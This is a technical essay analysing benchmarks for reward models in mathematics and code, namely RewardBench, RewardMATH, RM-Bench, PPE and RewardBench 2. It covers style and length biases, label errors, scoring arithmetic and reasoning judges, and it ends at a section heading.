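Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) made this their main objection to RewardBench in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* and built a replacement, RewardMATH. They point out that people often skip steps when writing solutions, so human solutions look different from machine-generated ones whether or not the mathematics is right. In a follow-up paper, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025), they found that the human solutions averaged 218.9 tokens and the machine-generated ones 407.1.

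Many reward models favour long answers, so Lambert and colleagues tried to make RewardBench's chosen answers about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. This was a reasonable way to stop models from scoring well by preferring long answers, but in the mathematics pairs it lets them score well by preferring short ones. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the format of the reasoning pairs might contain spurious correlations.

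Their own results hint at this. A language model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model. Its score for an answer depends on how much more probable the answer is under the trained model than under the starting model. Lambert and colleagues also tested 14 such models using only the answer's probability under the trained model. This score penalizes length, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. All 14 models did worse on Chat Hard and Safety, by about 10 to 49 points, but 11 improved on Reasoning, one of them by 13.7 points.

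We would expect this if a preference for short text helps on the mathematics pairs, where the lengths differ most. But it isn't conclusive, because the Reasoning score mixes mathematics with code, and some models may have been trained on the reference solutions.

More direct evidence comes from the 2025 follow-up, in which Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions and left the wrong solutions unchanged. The chosen solutions should have been as mathematically correct as before, yet the score of Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, a reward model with only 1.4 billion parameters, dropped significantly. Kim and colleagues interpreted this as a length bias. The problem may also extend beyond length. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found in *reWordBench* that small changes to the input lowered the accuracy of top reward models, sometimes to below random guessing.

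### Are a fifth of the labels wrong?

Another objection, from RewardMATH's project page, is that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are incorrect. The claim is hard to check because the page attributes the figure to unnamed "recent findings" and doesn't specify whether it refers to steps or whole solutions.

PRM800K consists of about 800,000 labels, each of which marks a single step of a model's solution. The chosen solution in a RewardBench pair is the reference solution, so it does not depend on these labels. The rejected solution only has to be wrong somewhere, so one with a final answer of 78 instead of 77 qualifies even if an annotator mislabelled half of its steps. An annotation error harms the benchmark only when it causes a correct solution to be used as the rejected one. Lambert and colleagues say they validated their pairs by hand, which should have caught some of these cases.

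The scores give a rough check on how many pairs are mislabeled. Suppose that a fifth of the rejected solutions were correct. A reward model that tracked only correctness would pass the 80% of pairs that are sound and, by chance, about half of the others, for a score of about 90%. The best reward models score above 95%. So either far fewer than a fifth of the pairs are faulty, or the best reward models get part of their score from something other than correctness, such as a preference for the human style. The first seems more likely, but in neither case are label errors the main problem with these pairs, because random errors would lower scores, while the style gap raises them.

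### One right solution against nine wrong ones

RewardMATH changes both the correct and the wrong solutions. A language model rewrites the human reference as a step-by-step solution, so the correct solution looks machine-written, as the wrong ones do. The reward model then scores it along with nine wrong solutions from several language models.

In the 2025 follow-up, Kim and colleagues describe how they rebuilt this design. They gave GPT-4o the human solution and told it to write its own version step by step. Eleven language models, from GPT-4o down to small open models, generated the wrong solutions, and none contributed more than 12.6% of them. This variety matters because different models tend to make different mistakes, and a reward model may recognise some but not others.

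RewardMATH has two metrics. Accuracy credits a reward model only when the correct solution outscores all nine wrong ones. Mean reciprocal rank gives partial credit by averaging 1 divided by the correct solution's rank. The table compares both with the share of wrong solutions that the correct one outscores, which is what pairwise accuracy would measure on the same ten solutions.

| Place of the correct solution | Strict accuracy | Reciprocal rank | Rivals beaten |
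|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1.00 | 9 of 9 |
| 2nd | 0 | 0.50 | 8 of 9 |
| 5th | 0 | 0.20 | 5 of 9 |
| 10th | 0 | 0.10 | 0 of 9 |

Random guessing gives a strict accuracy of 10% and a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.29. A reward model that always ranked the correct solution second would have a pairwise accuracy of 89% and a strict accuracy of zero.

*AceMath* reports that most models score about 30% or lower on RewardMATH, compared with more than 95% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. On the RewardMATH project page, most generative reward models outside the GPT-4 family score close to zero, although random guessing without ties would get 10%. According to the page, these models tend to give every solution the same grade when they grade solutions one at a time, and a tie does not count as a win. This is a real weakness if a developer wants to use the grades as rewards. But grading solutions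 one at a time is a different task from comparing two side by side, so part of these models' drop in score comes from the change in format.

The order of the scalar models changed too. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, one of the top models on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, scored lower on RewardMATH than Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which had come last on RewardBench. Beaver was trained on preference data about safety rather than mathematics. Internlm2-7b-reward came first on RewardMATH.

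RewardBench also tested Oasst on code. Oasst's Reasoning score, the average of its mathematics and code scores, was 77.5. If its mathematics score was 95, for example, its code score must have been 60, not far above guessing. A reward model that relied on style would show this kind of split, because style helps with the mathematics pairs but not with finding a single wrong symbol in a program.

### How much of the fall is arithmetic

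Requiring a reward model to score the correct solution above all nine incorrect ones would lower its accuracy even if each comparison were as easy as before. If the comparisons were independent, a model with 95% pairwise accuracy would get all nine right with probability 0.95⁹, or about 63%. With 90% pairwise accuracy, the probability would be about 39%. So if a model's score fell from 95% to 63%, we would learn nothing new about the model.

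The nine comparisons for each problem are not independent, however, because they all involve the same correct solution. If the reward model gives that solution an unusually low score, several incorrect solutions will probably outscore it, so the failures are concentrated on fewer problems. A model that scores at random has a strict accuracy of 10%, because each of the ten solutions is equally likely to score highest. If the comparisons were independent, its strict accuracy would be 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%.

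A more realistic assumption is that the reward model's scores for right and wrong solutions follow two normal distributions with the same variance, and that each score is drawn independently. The table shows what each assumption implies, along with the lowest possible strict accuracy, which occurs when every lost comparison falls on a different problem.

| Pairwise accuracy | Lowest possible strict accuracy | If comparisons are independent | If scores follow normal curves |
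|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 55% | 63% | 77% |
| 90% | 10% | 39% | 61% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.2% | 10% |

A reward model that scores 95% on RewardBench's mathematics and 30% on RewardMATH, in line with the rounded figures in *AceMath*, fails on 70% of the RewardMATH problems. Each failure means losing at least one of nine comparisons, so the model loses at least 7.8% of its comparisons (70% divided by nine), more than the 5% it lost on RewardBench. Whether or not the comparisons are independent, the extra rival solutions alone cannot explain the lower score, so the individual comparisons must also be harder.

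How much harder the individual comparisons are depends on the assumption. Under independence, the extra rivals account for 32 of the 65 points lost, and a strict score of 30% implies a pairwise accuracy of about 87%. With normal curves, they account for only 18 points, and the implied pairwise accuracy is about 73%. The share of lost comparisons has therefore risen from 5% to between 13% and 27%. The normal-curve estimate is probably closer, since assuming independence gives the wrong result even for random guessing.

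### Crossing the two designs

Scores are lower on RewardMATH because each correct solution must outscore several incorrect ones. Adding incorrect solutions could lower every model's score without making the benchmark a better measurement. To find out which change made the test more informative, Kim et al. (2024) combined the correct and incorrect solutions from RewardBench and RewardMATH in different ways. They concluded that it mattered both to match the styles of correct and incorrect solutions and to use several incorrect ones.

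The 2025 follow-up has a larger version of the experiment, with 16 designs and 14 reward models. For each reward model, Kim and colleagues measured overoptimisation in best-of-N, meaning how far the reward model's scores depart from true accuracy as N grows. They then calculated r², the share of the variation in overoptimisation that a design's scores account for. It runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all). These are six of the designs, with answers from a policy called MetaMATH-Mistral-7B:

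| Correct solution | Wrong solution | Scoring | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair, as in RewardBench | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 0.18 |
| Human | One from a random model | One pair | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One from a random model | One pair | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | Nine from random models | Average of nine pairs | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | Nine from random models | Must beat all nine, as in RewardMATH | 0.94 |

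Replacing the solutions on just one side of the pair helps only a little. Replacing both raises r² from 0.03 to 0.82, even though the format is still a single pair. This is plausibly because one unusual side is enough to create a style gap. GPT-4o's rewrites still differ in length from the old GPT-4 solutions, though less than the human solutions do, and the human solutions differ from all the others.

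Part of that jump also comes from drawing the incorrect solutions from many models. When Kim and colleagues took all of them from a single model, r² was 0.50 with Gemma 2 27B and 0.68 with Qwen 1.5 7B, so the result depended on which model wrote them.

The nine incorrect solutions add less than we might expect from the drop in scores. Averaging nine comparisons instead of making one raises r² with best-of-N results only from 0.82 to 0.85, while requiring the correct solution to beat all nine raises it to 0.94. With a second policy, Llama 3 8B, the corresponding figures are 0.60, 0.64 and 0.80, so the strict rule makes more difference there. Its advantage fits the way best-of-N works, since best-of-N keeps only the top answer and a single overrated wrong solution is enough to spoil the result. The advantage might be smaller for a use that depends on the whole ranking.

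Adding more wrong solutions to each comparison helps little if they resemble each other. The r² was 0.21 when the three wrong solutions were restyled versions of a single GPT-4o solution, compared with 0.92 when they came from different models.

With only 14 reward models, small differences between designs could be chance, but a gap between 0.03 and 0.82 is much harder to dismiss. It suggests that the pairwise format was not the main fault of RewardBench's mathematics section. Well-matched pairs from varied sources would have fixed most of it, at least for comparing reward models on overoptimisation. (Kim and colleagues also report that RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with the results of optimised policies and RewardBench scores hardly at all.)

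### What RewardMATH leaves open

In the 2025 version of the design, GPT-4o wrote every correct solution but only 5% of the wrong ones, so a reward model could still gain from recognising GPT-4o's prose without following the argument. Drawing the correct solutions from several models as well would remove this clue, and Kim and colleagues include such designs among their 16. One of these used three correct and three wrong solutions from random models and required every correct one to beat every wrong one. Its r² was also 0.94, so the clue doesn't seem to have distorted the results much, at least for these reward models.

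Using nine rivals also means that label errors affect more problems. *AceMath* warns that automatic checkers sometimes mark correct answers as wrong because of their format, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. If this happened to 1% of the supposedly wrong solutions, about 8.6% of problems would have at least one correct solution among the nine rivals, compared with 1% of problems if there were only one rival. On those problems, even a reward model that tracked correctness perfectly might not rank the designated solution above the mislabeled one.

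Some evidence suggests that RewardMATH scores reflect mathematical ability. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), which uses language models as reward models without further training, tested eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Their RewardMATH scores had a correlation of 0.83 with their scores for solving MATH problems. This is reassuring, because a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters came near the top of the earlier benchmark. But RewardMATH, like RewardBench, draws on MATH problems, so a model that had memorised the answers would do well at both solving and judging.

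## RM-Bench and the separation of correctness from style

RewardMATH made RewardBench's correct solutions look more like the incorrect ones. *RM-Bench* controls style more tightly. The same language model writes both answers in a mathematics or code pair, and each answer appears in three styles, so the results show how much style alone can change a reward model's scores.

Benchmark builders often save money on test pairs by having a strong language model write the better answer and a weak one write the worse. RM-Bench was a response to this practice. A reward model can score well on such pairs by recognising the strong model's style. The two answers also tend to differ in so many ways that the pair is a poor test of whether the reward model can spot a small mistake. RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which use human-written solutions, have much the same flaw.

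One of the paper's examples is a question about Schrödinger's cat. The correct one-sentence answer says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a scalar reward model, gave the correct sentence 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, which counts as a pass. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. The padding changed the score far more than the factual error did, and enough to rank the wrong answer first.

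### One model writes both answers

The mathematics problems come from MATH and the programming tasks from HumanEvalPack, both of which RewardBench also used. GPT-4o answers each prompt several times, and a program checks the answers against the reference answer or the unit tests. The RM-Bench team kept one correct and one incorrect answer to each prompt and dropped the prompt if GPT-4o had produced only one kind. (For the chat pairs, they had GPT-4o plant a factual error in a correct answer.)

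GPT-4o tends to write long answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold type and lists, so the sampled answers serve as the Markdown versions. GPT-4o then removes the formatting to produce a detailed version in plain text, and summarises that to produce a concise version. The mathematics answers have these average lengths in tokens:

| Style | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
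| Concise | 319 | 321 |
| Detailed | 500 | 504 |
| Detailed with Markdown | 720 | 720 |

Within each style, length is almost no help in telling which answer is correct, unlike in RewardBench's mathematics pairs.

The RM-Bench paper reports taking 447 prompts from MATH and keeping 529, although its procedure can only remove prompts. The published scores show that the benchmark has 529 mathematics problems. The Normal score pools three comparisons per problem, so it must be a whole number of passes out of 1,587 if there are 529 problems, or out of 1,341 if there are 447. The top-ranked reward model's Normal score in mathematics was 65.91%, which is 1,046 out of 1,587, and no whole number out of 1,341 gives that percentage. The figure of 447 probably came from RewardBench, which has exactly that many mathematics pairs.

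The paper reports that 228 of 984 code prompts remained, and 984 is again the same number as in RewardBench. The chat section has a similar discrepancy, with 183 samples in the text and 129 in a table. The published chat scores fit 183.

### Nine comparisons for each problem

Three versions of the correct answer and three of the incorrect one make nine comparisons. Suppose the problem is again to add the primes less than 20, and an invented reward model gives a concise wrong answer 1.0. It adds 0.3 if the answer is correct, 0.5 if it is detailed, and a further 0.4 if it uses Markdown. The scores are in brackets:

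| | Wrong, concise (1.0) | Wrong, detailed (1.5) | Wrong, Markdown (1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise (1.3)** | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| **Right, detailed (1.8)** | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| **Right, Markdown (2.2)** | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Normal accuracy is the share of passes on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where both answers have the same style. Here it is 100%. Easy accuracy is the share of passes below the diagonal, where the correct answer has the richer style, and it is also 100%. Hard accuracy is the share of passes above the diagonal, where the incorrect answer has the richer style, and it is 0%. The average over all nine comparisons is 67%.

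This reward model always scores the wrong answer 0.3 lower than the right answer in the same style, so it does detect the mistake. It fails the Hard comparisons because detail and formatting raise its scores more than correctness does. If it added 0.6 for a correct answer instead of 0.3, it would pass two of the three Hard comparisons, and with anything above 0.9 it would pass all three.

The Hard score can mislead when read alone. A reward model that ignored correctness and always chose the plainer style would score 100% on Hard, 0% on Easy and about 50% on Normal, for the same average as random guessing. One that always chose the richer style would have the same average, with the Easy and Hard scores reversed.

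### The results in 2024

RM-Bench tested nearly 40 reward models. The best was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model with an average of 70.1%. Its Hard accuracy was 46.6%, an average that weights four domains equally and was raised by a score of about 93% in safety. Many safety pairs contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, which is easy to recognise in any style. The model scored only 28.4% on the Hard comparisons in mathematics and 30.7% on those in code.

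Its mathematics scores were 87.6% on Easy, 65.9% on Normal and 28.4% on Hard, which suggests that style counted about twice as much as correctness. This rough estimate assumes that the difference between the two answers' scores follows a normal distribution with the same spread in all nine comparisons. The Normal accuracy then implies that correctness shifts the difference by about 0.4 standard deviations in favour of the right answer, and the gap between Easy and Hard implies that style shifts it by almost 0.9.

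*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same reward model scores 96.2% on RewardBench's Reasoning section, so its code score there must be at least 92.4%. On RM-Bench's code pairs, it scores only 56.9% even when both answers have the same style. Style cannot explain this drop, because RewardBench's correct and incorrect programs already looked alike. The drop more likely comes from the kind of error. RM-Bench's wrong programs contain mistakes that GPT-4o, a strong model, made while trying to solve the task, and these may be much harder to spot than RewardBench's small bugs.

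Six of the models scored above 60% on the Hard comparisons in mathematics, but four of them scored below 50% on Easy, so those four mostly preferred plainer answers. The other two were InternLM2 reward models. The smaller one, with 7 billion parameters, scored 75.5% on Easy, 71.6% on Normal and 67.0% on Hard, so style affected it fairly little. It had the best mathematics average, 71.4%, and came first on RewardMATH. However, its code average was 49.7%, no better than guessing.

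### Where the preference for style comes from

The InternLM2 result suggests that scalar reward models don't have to favour rich formatting. Four others in the study show how much depends on the training data. They come from the same series, have 13 billion parameters each, and learned from samples of 60,000 comparisons, but the comparisons came from different datasets. Their mathematics scores were:

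| Training comparisons | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 88.1% | 50.9% | 13.9% |
| StackExchange | 85.8% | 51.2% | 15.9% |
| HH-RLHF | 70.6% | 56.3% | 36.0% |
| Nectar | 32.1% | 47.8% | 63.6% |

The models trained on Chatbot Arena and StackExchange chose the richer style most of the time, and the one trained on Nectar chose the plainer style. None of the four did much better than guessing when the styles matched. If we looked only at the Hard column, the Nectar model would seem the best judge of mathematics, although it has the lowest Normal score.

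A reward model can learn even cruder shortcuts from accidents in its training data. Chen and colleagues examined a widely used set of 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the developer of the top-ranked model. In one part, which made up about 30% of the set and was mainly mathematics and code, all the rejected answers contained a formatting marker from a chat template and none of the chosen answers did. A reward model could learn to look for the marker and ignore the mathematics, so the researchers excluded this part from their own training data.

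One proposed remedy is to have the reward model score qualities such as correctness and verbosity separately. *RM-Bench* tested this with NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The model's correctness scores separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones in safety, but the two groups overlapped heavily in mathematics and code, where a separate correctness score is of little use if the model cannot find the error.

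A policy trained with DPO can also serve as the reward model. Trained on the same comparisons, these policies averaged 2 to 5 points higher than scalar models. The advantage disappeared when the score left out the starting model's probability. RM-Bench suggests that the starting model accounts for the improvement, possibly because dividing by its probability removes part of what makes some texts likely regardless of their correctness.

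### Judges that reason first

Since 2024, the largest gains have come from generative reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose. RM-R1 is a family of such models, each of which compares two answers and ends with a verdict for one. In the version made from ordinary instruction-following models, the prompt tells the judge to solve any mathematics or code problem itself before evaluating the answers. This version is trained first on about 9,000 worked judgements by stronger models, then by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for choosing the right answer and −1 for the wrong one. A second version starts from models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output and skips the first training stage.

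Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, split the judgement into two turns. In the first turn, their judge, BR-RM, picks up to three criteria that matter for the prompt, such as logical reasoning or computational precision, and lists suspected faults in each answer. In the second, it rereads both answers using that list and gives its verdict.

| Reward model | Mathematics | Code | Hard, all domains | Average |
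|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B (scalar) | 60.6% | 54.5% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| INF-ORM, 70B (scalar) | 65.6% | 56.8% | 44.8% | 70.9% |
| RM-R1, 32B, from an instruction-following model | 80.2% | 66.8% | 70.4% | 79.1% |
| RM-R1, 32B, from a reasoning model | 91.8% | 74.1% | 76.7% | 83.9% |
| BR-RM, 8B | 94.1% | 77.0% | 76.1% | 85.0% |
| BR-RM, 14B | 92.6% | 79.8% | 77.6% | 85.9% |

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, report a similar average of 86.3% for a judge based on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model.

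The mathematics averages also put an upper limit on how much style can still affect accuracy. BR-RM's 8-billion-parameter version averages 94.1% in mathematics across Easy, Normal and Hard. Even if it scored 100% on Easy and Normal, its Hard accuracy must be at least 82.3%, compared with 28.4% for the best model of 2024.

These judges are slow. Jiao and colleagues measured 9.5 seconds per comparison for the 8-billion-parameter BR-RM on two H100 processors, compared with 0.015 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter scalar model. The second turn seems to matter less than the reasoning itself, because a single-turn version scored only half a point lower on RM-Bench.

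### Does the benchmark measure reasoning after all?

Reward models that reason do much better on RM-Bench, so the benchmark seems to measure reasoning, which counts against the view that pairwise benchmarks are a weak test of it. Two comparisons by Chen and colleagues are stronger evidence for this objection than the table. They trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same data either to give only a verdict or to reason first, and reasoning first raised the average from 75.4% to 79.1%. They also trained 7-billion-parameter judges from an instruction-following model and from a reasoning model. The judge built from the reasoning model scored 83.9% in mathematics, against 67.0% for the other, while the two were within three points of each other in chat and code.

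So the mathematics score does depend on mathematical ability, which is more than we could say of RewardBench's pairs. But the ability in question may be solving the problem, and a judge can do that without following either candidate's argument. Take a judge that works out its own final answer, picks the candidate with the same result and tosses a coin if neither matches. If it solves a share *a* of the problems, and its own wrong answers never match the incorrect candidate, its expected accuracy is

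a + (1 − a) / 2 = (1 + a) / 2

A judge that solved 88% of the problems would therefore score 94%, about the same as the best judge in the table, without reading any of the working. Style would not affect its score either, as long as every version included the final answer. If it sometimes made the same mistake as the incorrect candidate, it would have to solve somewhat more of the problems to get the same score.

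A judge may be able to pick the correct answer without solving the problem, by checking a single value on which the two candidates disagree. One of the mathematics pairs asks for the domain of f(x) = tan(arccos(x²)), the values of x for which the function is defined. The correct answer is every number from −1 to 1 except 0. The incorrect answer is every number from −1 up to but not including 1. Checking x = 0 is enough to reject the incorrect answer, which includes 0, because arccos(0) is π/2, where the tangent is undefined.

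Solving problems and testing values are kinds of reasoning, and a developer may not care how a judge reaches the right verdict. But when the judge cannot solve a problem, it would have to find the faulty step in someone else's argument, and the mathematics score does not show whether it can. The score also does not show how these judges do on harder problems or on the output of reasoning models.

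Code is a better test in this respect, since two correct programs can look different and there is no short final answer to compare. Scores on code are lower, but they can still be hard to interpret. Jiao and colleagues present a case from RM-Bench in which BR-RM compares two C++ functions, finds no critical error in either and describes their logic as identical. It prefers the first because the second has its example program commented out. Because of how the benchmark is built, one of the two must have failed its unit tests. Either BR-RM missed the bug, or the failure had nothing to do with the logic. In both cases BR-RM based its verdict on presentation, which RM-Bench was meant to separate from correctness.

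As with RewardMATH, familiarity with the MATH problems could also raise the scores. The judges' own mathematics training does not seem to be the main cause. When Jiao and colleagues removed a set of 10,000 mathematics preference pairs from BR-RM's training data, its RM-Bench average fell by less than one point. The problems may still have been in the underlying language models' earlier training data.

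### Limits of the pairs

All the mathematics and code answers in RM-Bench come from GPT-4o. A reward model therefore can't score higher by recognising which model wrote an answer, but the mistakes also all come from one model. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, single pairs predicted overoptimisation less well under that condition.

RM-Bench's selection rule also limits how hard its problems are. It keeps a problem only if GPT-4o solved it at least once and failed at least once, which excludes any problem GPT-4o always failed. That limit was reasonable in 2024, but current policies solve much harder problems than those in MATH, and developers most need a good reward model where a policy often fails. The longest versions of the responses average 720 tokens, whereas a reasoning model may write many thousands before it answers.

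Each comparison also has exactly one answer with the right final result, so a judge never has to report that both answers are wrong, or choose between two correct results when one rests on faulty steps. A solution that reached 77 from a wrong list of primes would count as the correct answer, and a judge would not score higher for noticing the mistake.

The benchmark varies only length and Markdown, but reward models have other biases. *RM-Bench* reports that one model strongly preferred code without any explanation, and suggests that stock phrases such as "think step by step" may also influence scores. The paper also finds a moderate correlation between RM-Bench scores and training results, but that correlation doesn't show what the pairs measure.

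The concise versions raise a different problem, because shortening a solution can remove evidence as well as style. In the longer versions of the incorrect answer about tan(arccos(x²)), GPT-4o excludes x² = 1 because arccos(1) = 0 and arccos(0) = π/2. Those values are correct, but they contradict the conclusion by showing that x² = 0 is the point to exclude. The concise version printed in the paper keeps the conclusion but omits both values. A judge can still catch the error by doing the calculation, but not by checking whether the argument is consistent.

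The same loss affects the Hard score. In two of its three comparisons, a concise correct answer faces a longer incorrect one, so a reward model that relies on visible working has less of it to support the right answer. Some of the apparent preference for style may be a preference for working that the model can check. Comparing a detailed correct answer in plain text with an incorrect one in Markdown would isolate formatting better, but the paper's scores for mathematics and code average this comparison with the other two.

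## Choosing among many sampled answers

Best-of-N selection is harder for a reward model than a pairwise comparison, because the model has to find a right answer among many from the same policy. RM-Bench takes both answers in a pair from one policy but compares only two at a time. RewardMATH uses ten solutions per problem but collects them from many models. Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), is closer to real use because its correctness part has 32 answers from a single policy for each prompt.

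The prompts come from five existing tests, including MATH and GPQA. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Four policies generated the answers: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. For MATH, a symbolic solver compares the final results with the reference answers, so 1¾ and 7/4 count as the same number.

### Best-of-K curves

PPE's main measurement simulates best-of-N at every size K from 1 to 32. For each K, PPE draws K of the 32 answers at random, takes the one the reward model scores highest, and records how often that answer is correct. Plotting that share against K gives the best-of-K curve.

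Suppose 12 of the 32 answers to the primes problem are right. A single random answer is right 37.5% of the time. A perfect reward model would succeed whenever the answers drawn included at least one right one, which happens 62% of the time with two answers, 87% with four and always with all 32. A real reward model succeeds less often, and the difference is the share of draws in which it picks a wrong answer even though a right one was available.

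Accuracy can also fall as K grows. If a wrong answer has the highest score of all 32, the reward model picks it in only one draw in 16 when K is 2, but in every draw when K is 32. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which did well on RewardMATH and *RM-Bench*, shows this pattern on Claude 3 Haiku's answers. Averaged over the five tests, its picks were right 56.5% of the time at the best K and only 46.2% of the time when K was 32. A benchmark with one pair per problem would be unlikely to reveal this, because the pair would usually not include the top-scoring wrong answer.

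Asking a generative judge to score 32 answers to every prompt would be cumbersome, so Frick and colleagues also draw five pairs of one right and one wrong answer from each set. The table gives results for some of the scalar models, a rule that always prefers the longer answer, and Claude 3.5 as a judge. The best-of-K columns show how often the chosen answer was right, and the next section explains the ROC area.

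| Selector | MATH, pairs | MATH, best-of-K | MATH, ROC area | GPQA, pairs | GPQA, best-of-K | GPQA, ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 79% | 61% | 0.76 | 59% | 50% | 0.60 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 73% | 55% | 0.72 | 55% | 46% | 0.56 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 71% | 51% | 0.66 | 57% | 47% | 0.55 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 50% | 0.68 | 57% | 47% | 0.56 |
| Longer answer wins | 50% | 35% | 0.53 | 48% | 42% | 0.51 |
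| Claude 3.5 as judge | 86% | – | – | 63% | – | – |

ArmoRM scored at least 94.6% on *RewardBench*'s mathematics pairs but 71% on the pairs here. Both sets use problems from MATH, and both test pairs, so the format cannot explain the difference. The sets differ mainly in where the answers come from. Here, one policy wrote both the right and the wrong answers, and the wrong ones are mistakes it made while trying to solve the problem.

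The judge's result depends heavily on its instructions. With prompts taken from two chat benchmarks, Claude 3.5 scored 86% on MATH using Arena-Hard's prompt but only 63% using AlpacaEval's. Arena-Hard's prompt requires the judge to write its own answer before comparing the candidates, which probably accounts for much of the gap. So, as with *RM-Bench*, a high score may mostly show that the judge can solve the problem.

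On GPQA, the best reward model's picks were right only eight percentage points more often than the length rule's. The questions are hard, but the labels may also help explain the small margin. A policy that guessed at random among four options would be right on about 8 of its 32 attempts, and PPE would label those answers correct however poor their reasoning was. A reward model that gave them low scores for poor reasoning would do worse on the benchmark.

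### Rescaled scores and missing problems

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the pass mark moves through all the scores. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

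Before computing the curve, Frick and colleagues rescale the scores within each prompt so that the lowest of the 32 becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This removes the prompt offset, so the curve isn't the pointwise test that pairwise benchmarks lack, even though it applies one pass mark to every problem. In the earlier threshold example with 100 problems, the raw scores give an area of 0.505. Rescaling raises it to 1, because every wrong answer then has a score of 0 and every right answer has a score of 1.

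Rescaling makes sense for a benchmark about best-of-N, where adding a constant to all the scores for a problem doesn't change which answer is selected. But it discards useful information if the reward model's scores have an absolute meaning. Suppose a model gives 32 answers to one problem probabilities of being correct between 0.01 and 0.05. Rescaling raises the best of them to 1, the same score as the best answer to another problem whose probability was 0.95.

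The rescaling doesn't make scores perfectly comparable across prompts, because a single unusually low score pushes the other 31 towards 1. This may partly explain why eight of the nine trained scalar models with both results have a smaller ROC area on MATH than their pairwise accuracy would suggest.

PPE also leaves out problems where a policy nearly always fails. Frick and colleagues drop every prompt whose 32 answers are all wrong or all right, because choosing among them makes no difference. They also drop most prompts with under 10% or over 90% right answers, so a prompt usually needs between 4 and 28 right answers to stay in. They make exceptions for tests that have very few valid prompts. The lower limit is partly meant to exclude lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning.

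In mathematics, the lower limit means that PPE includes few of the problems where selection could help most. Suppose a policy solves a problem 5% of the time. Thirty-two samples will include at least one right answer 81% of the time, so a good reward model could raise the success rate from 5% to 81%. A majority vote would seldom help, because so few of the answers would be right. But the chance of at least four right answers is only about 7%, so PPE would normally drop the problem. Since every problem it keeps has some right answers, PPE also doesn't test whether a reward model can tell when all the answers are wrong.

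In PPE, all 14 reward models, including the length rule, had a smaller average ROC area on GPT-4o mini's answers than on Gemma 2 9B's. For Athene-RM-70B, the area was 0.65 on GPT-4o mini's answers and 0.71 on Gemma 2 9B's. This fits the expectation that a stronger policy's mistakes are harder to spot, though the comparison is not exact because the policies answered different random selections of prompts.

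### One right answer in four

Another drawback of reusing MATH and GPQA is that developers test finished policies on the same problems, and a reward model may have seen them in training. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik and colleagues, therefore takes about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The team checked the prompts against twenty widely used tests and found no overlap.

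In five of the benchmark's six domains, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones. A reward model passes only if it gives the right answer the highest score, so random guessing scores 25%. Mathematics has 183 prompts, ranging from middle-school geometry and physics to university-level calculus and chemistry, and counts for a sixth of the overall score.

Real users' questions come without reference answers, so labelling took more work than in PPE. Eight language models each answered every question five times, and the most common result became the provisional reference answer. Llama 3.1 8B then judged whether each answer matched it, since users' questions often allow different units, rounding or wording. The researchers used these judgements to assemble sets of one right and three wrong answers. They checked all the mathematics sets by hand, because the most common result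 and Llama's judgements can both be wrong.

The hand check makes the labels more trustworthy than a vote alone would, but the vote still affects which problems get in. When most of the models get a problem wrong in the same way, the vote produces a false reference answer, and the check should reject the resulting set. Like PPE, the benchmark therefore probably has few problems that were hard for the models of its time.

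One quite easy published example is to classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right answer is acute scalene, but all three wrong answers say the triangle is obtuse, one of them because "80° is greater than 90°". When wrong answers share a mistake, a reward model that detects it in one will probably detect it in all of them, so the set tests little more than a pair would. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that extra wrong solutions help only if they differ.

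Taking answers from several models also lets a reward model use the style of each answer as a clue, which PPE avoids. In a separate experiment with 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, or from its close relatives. This complicates another of their results, in which reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 reached 71.6% in mathematics, compared with 69.9% for one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They attribute this to Qwen's strength in mathematics, which is plausible. But three of the eight models that wrote the answers are also from the Qwen family, and two of those are specialised for mathematics. If the Qwen models' answers are right more often than the others, favouring Qwen's style would also raise a reward model's score.

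### Gemini's lead in mathematics

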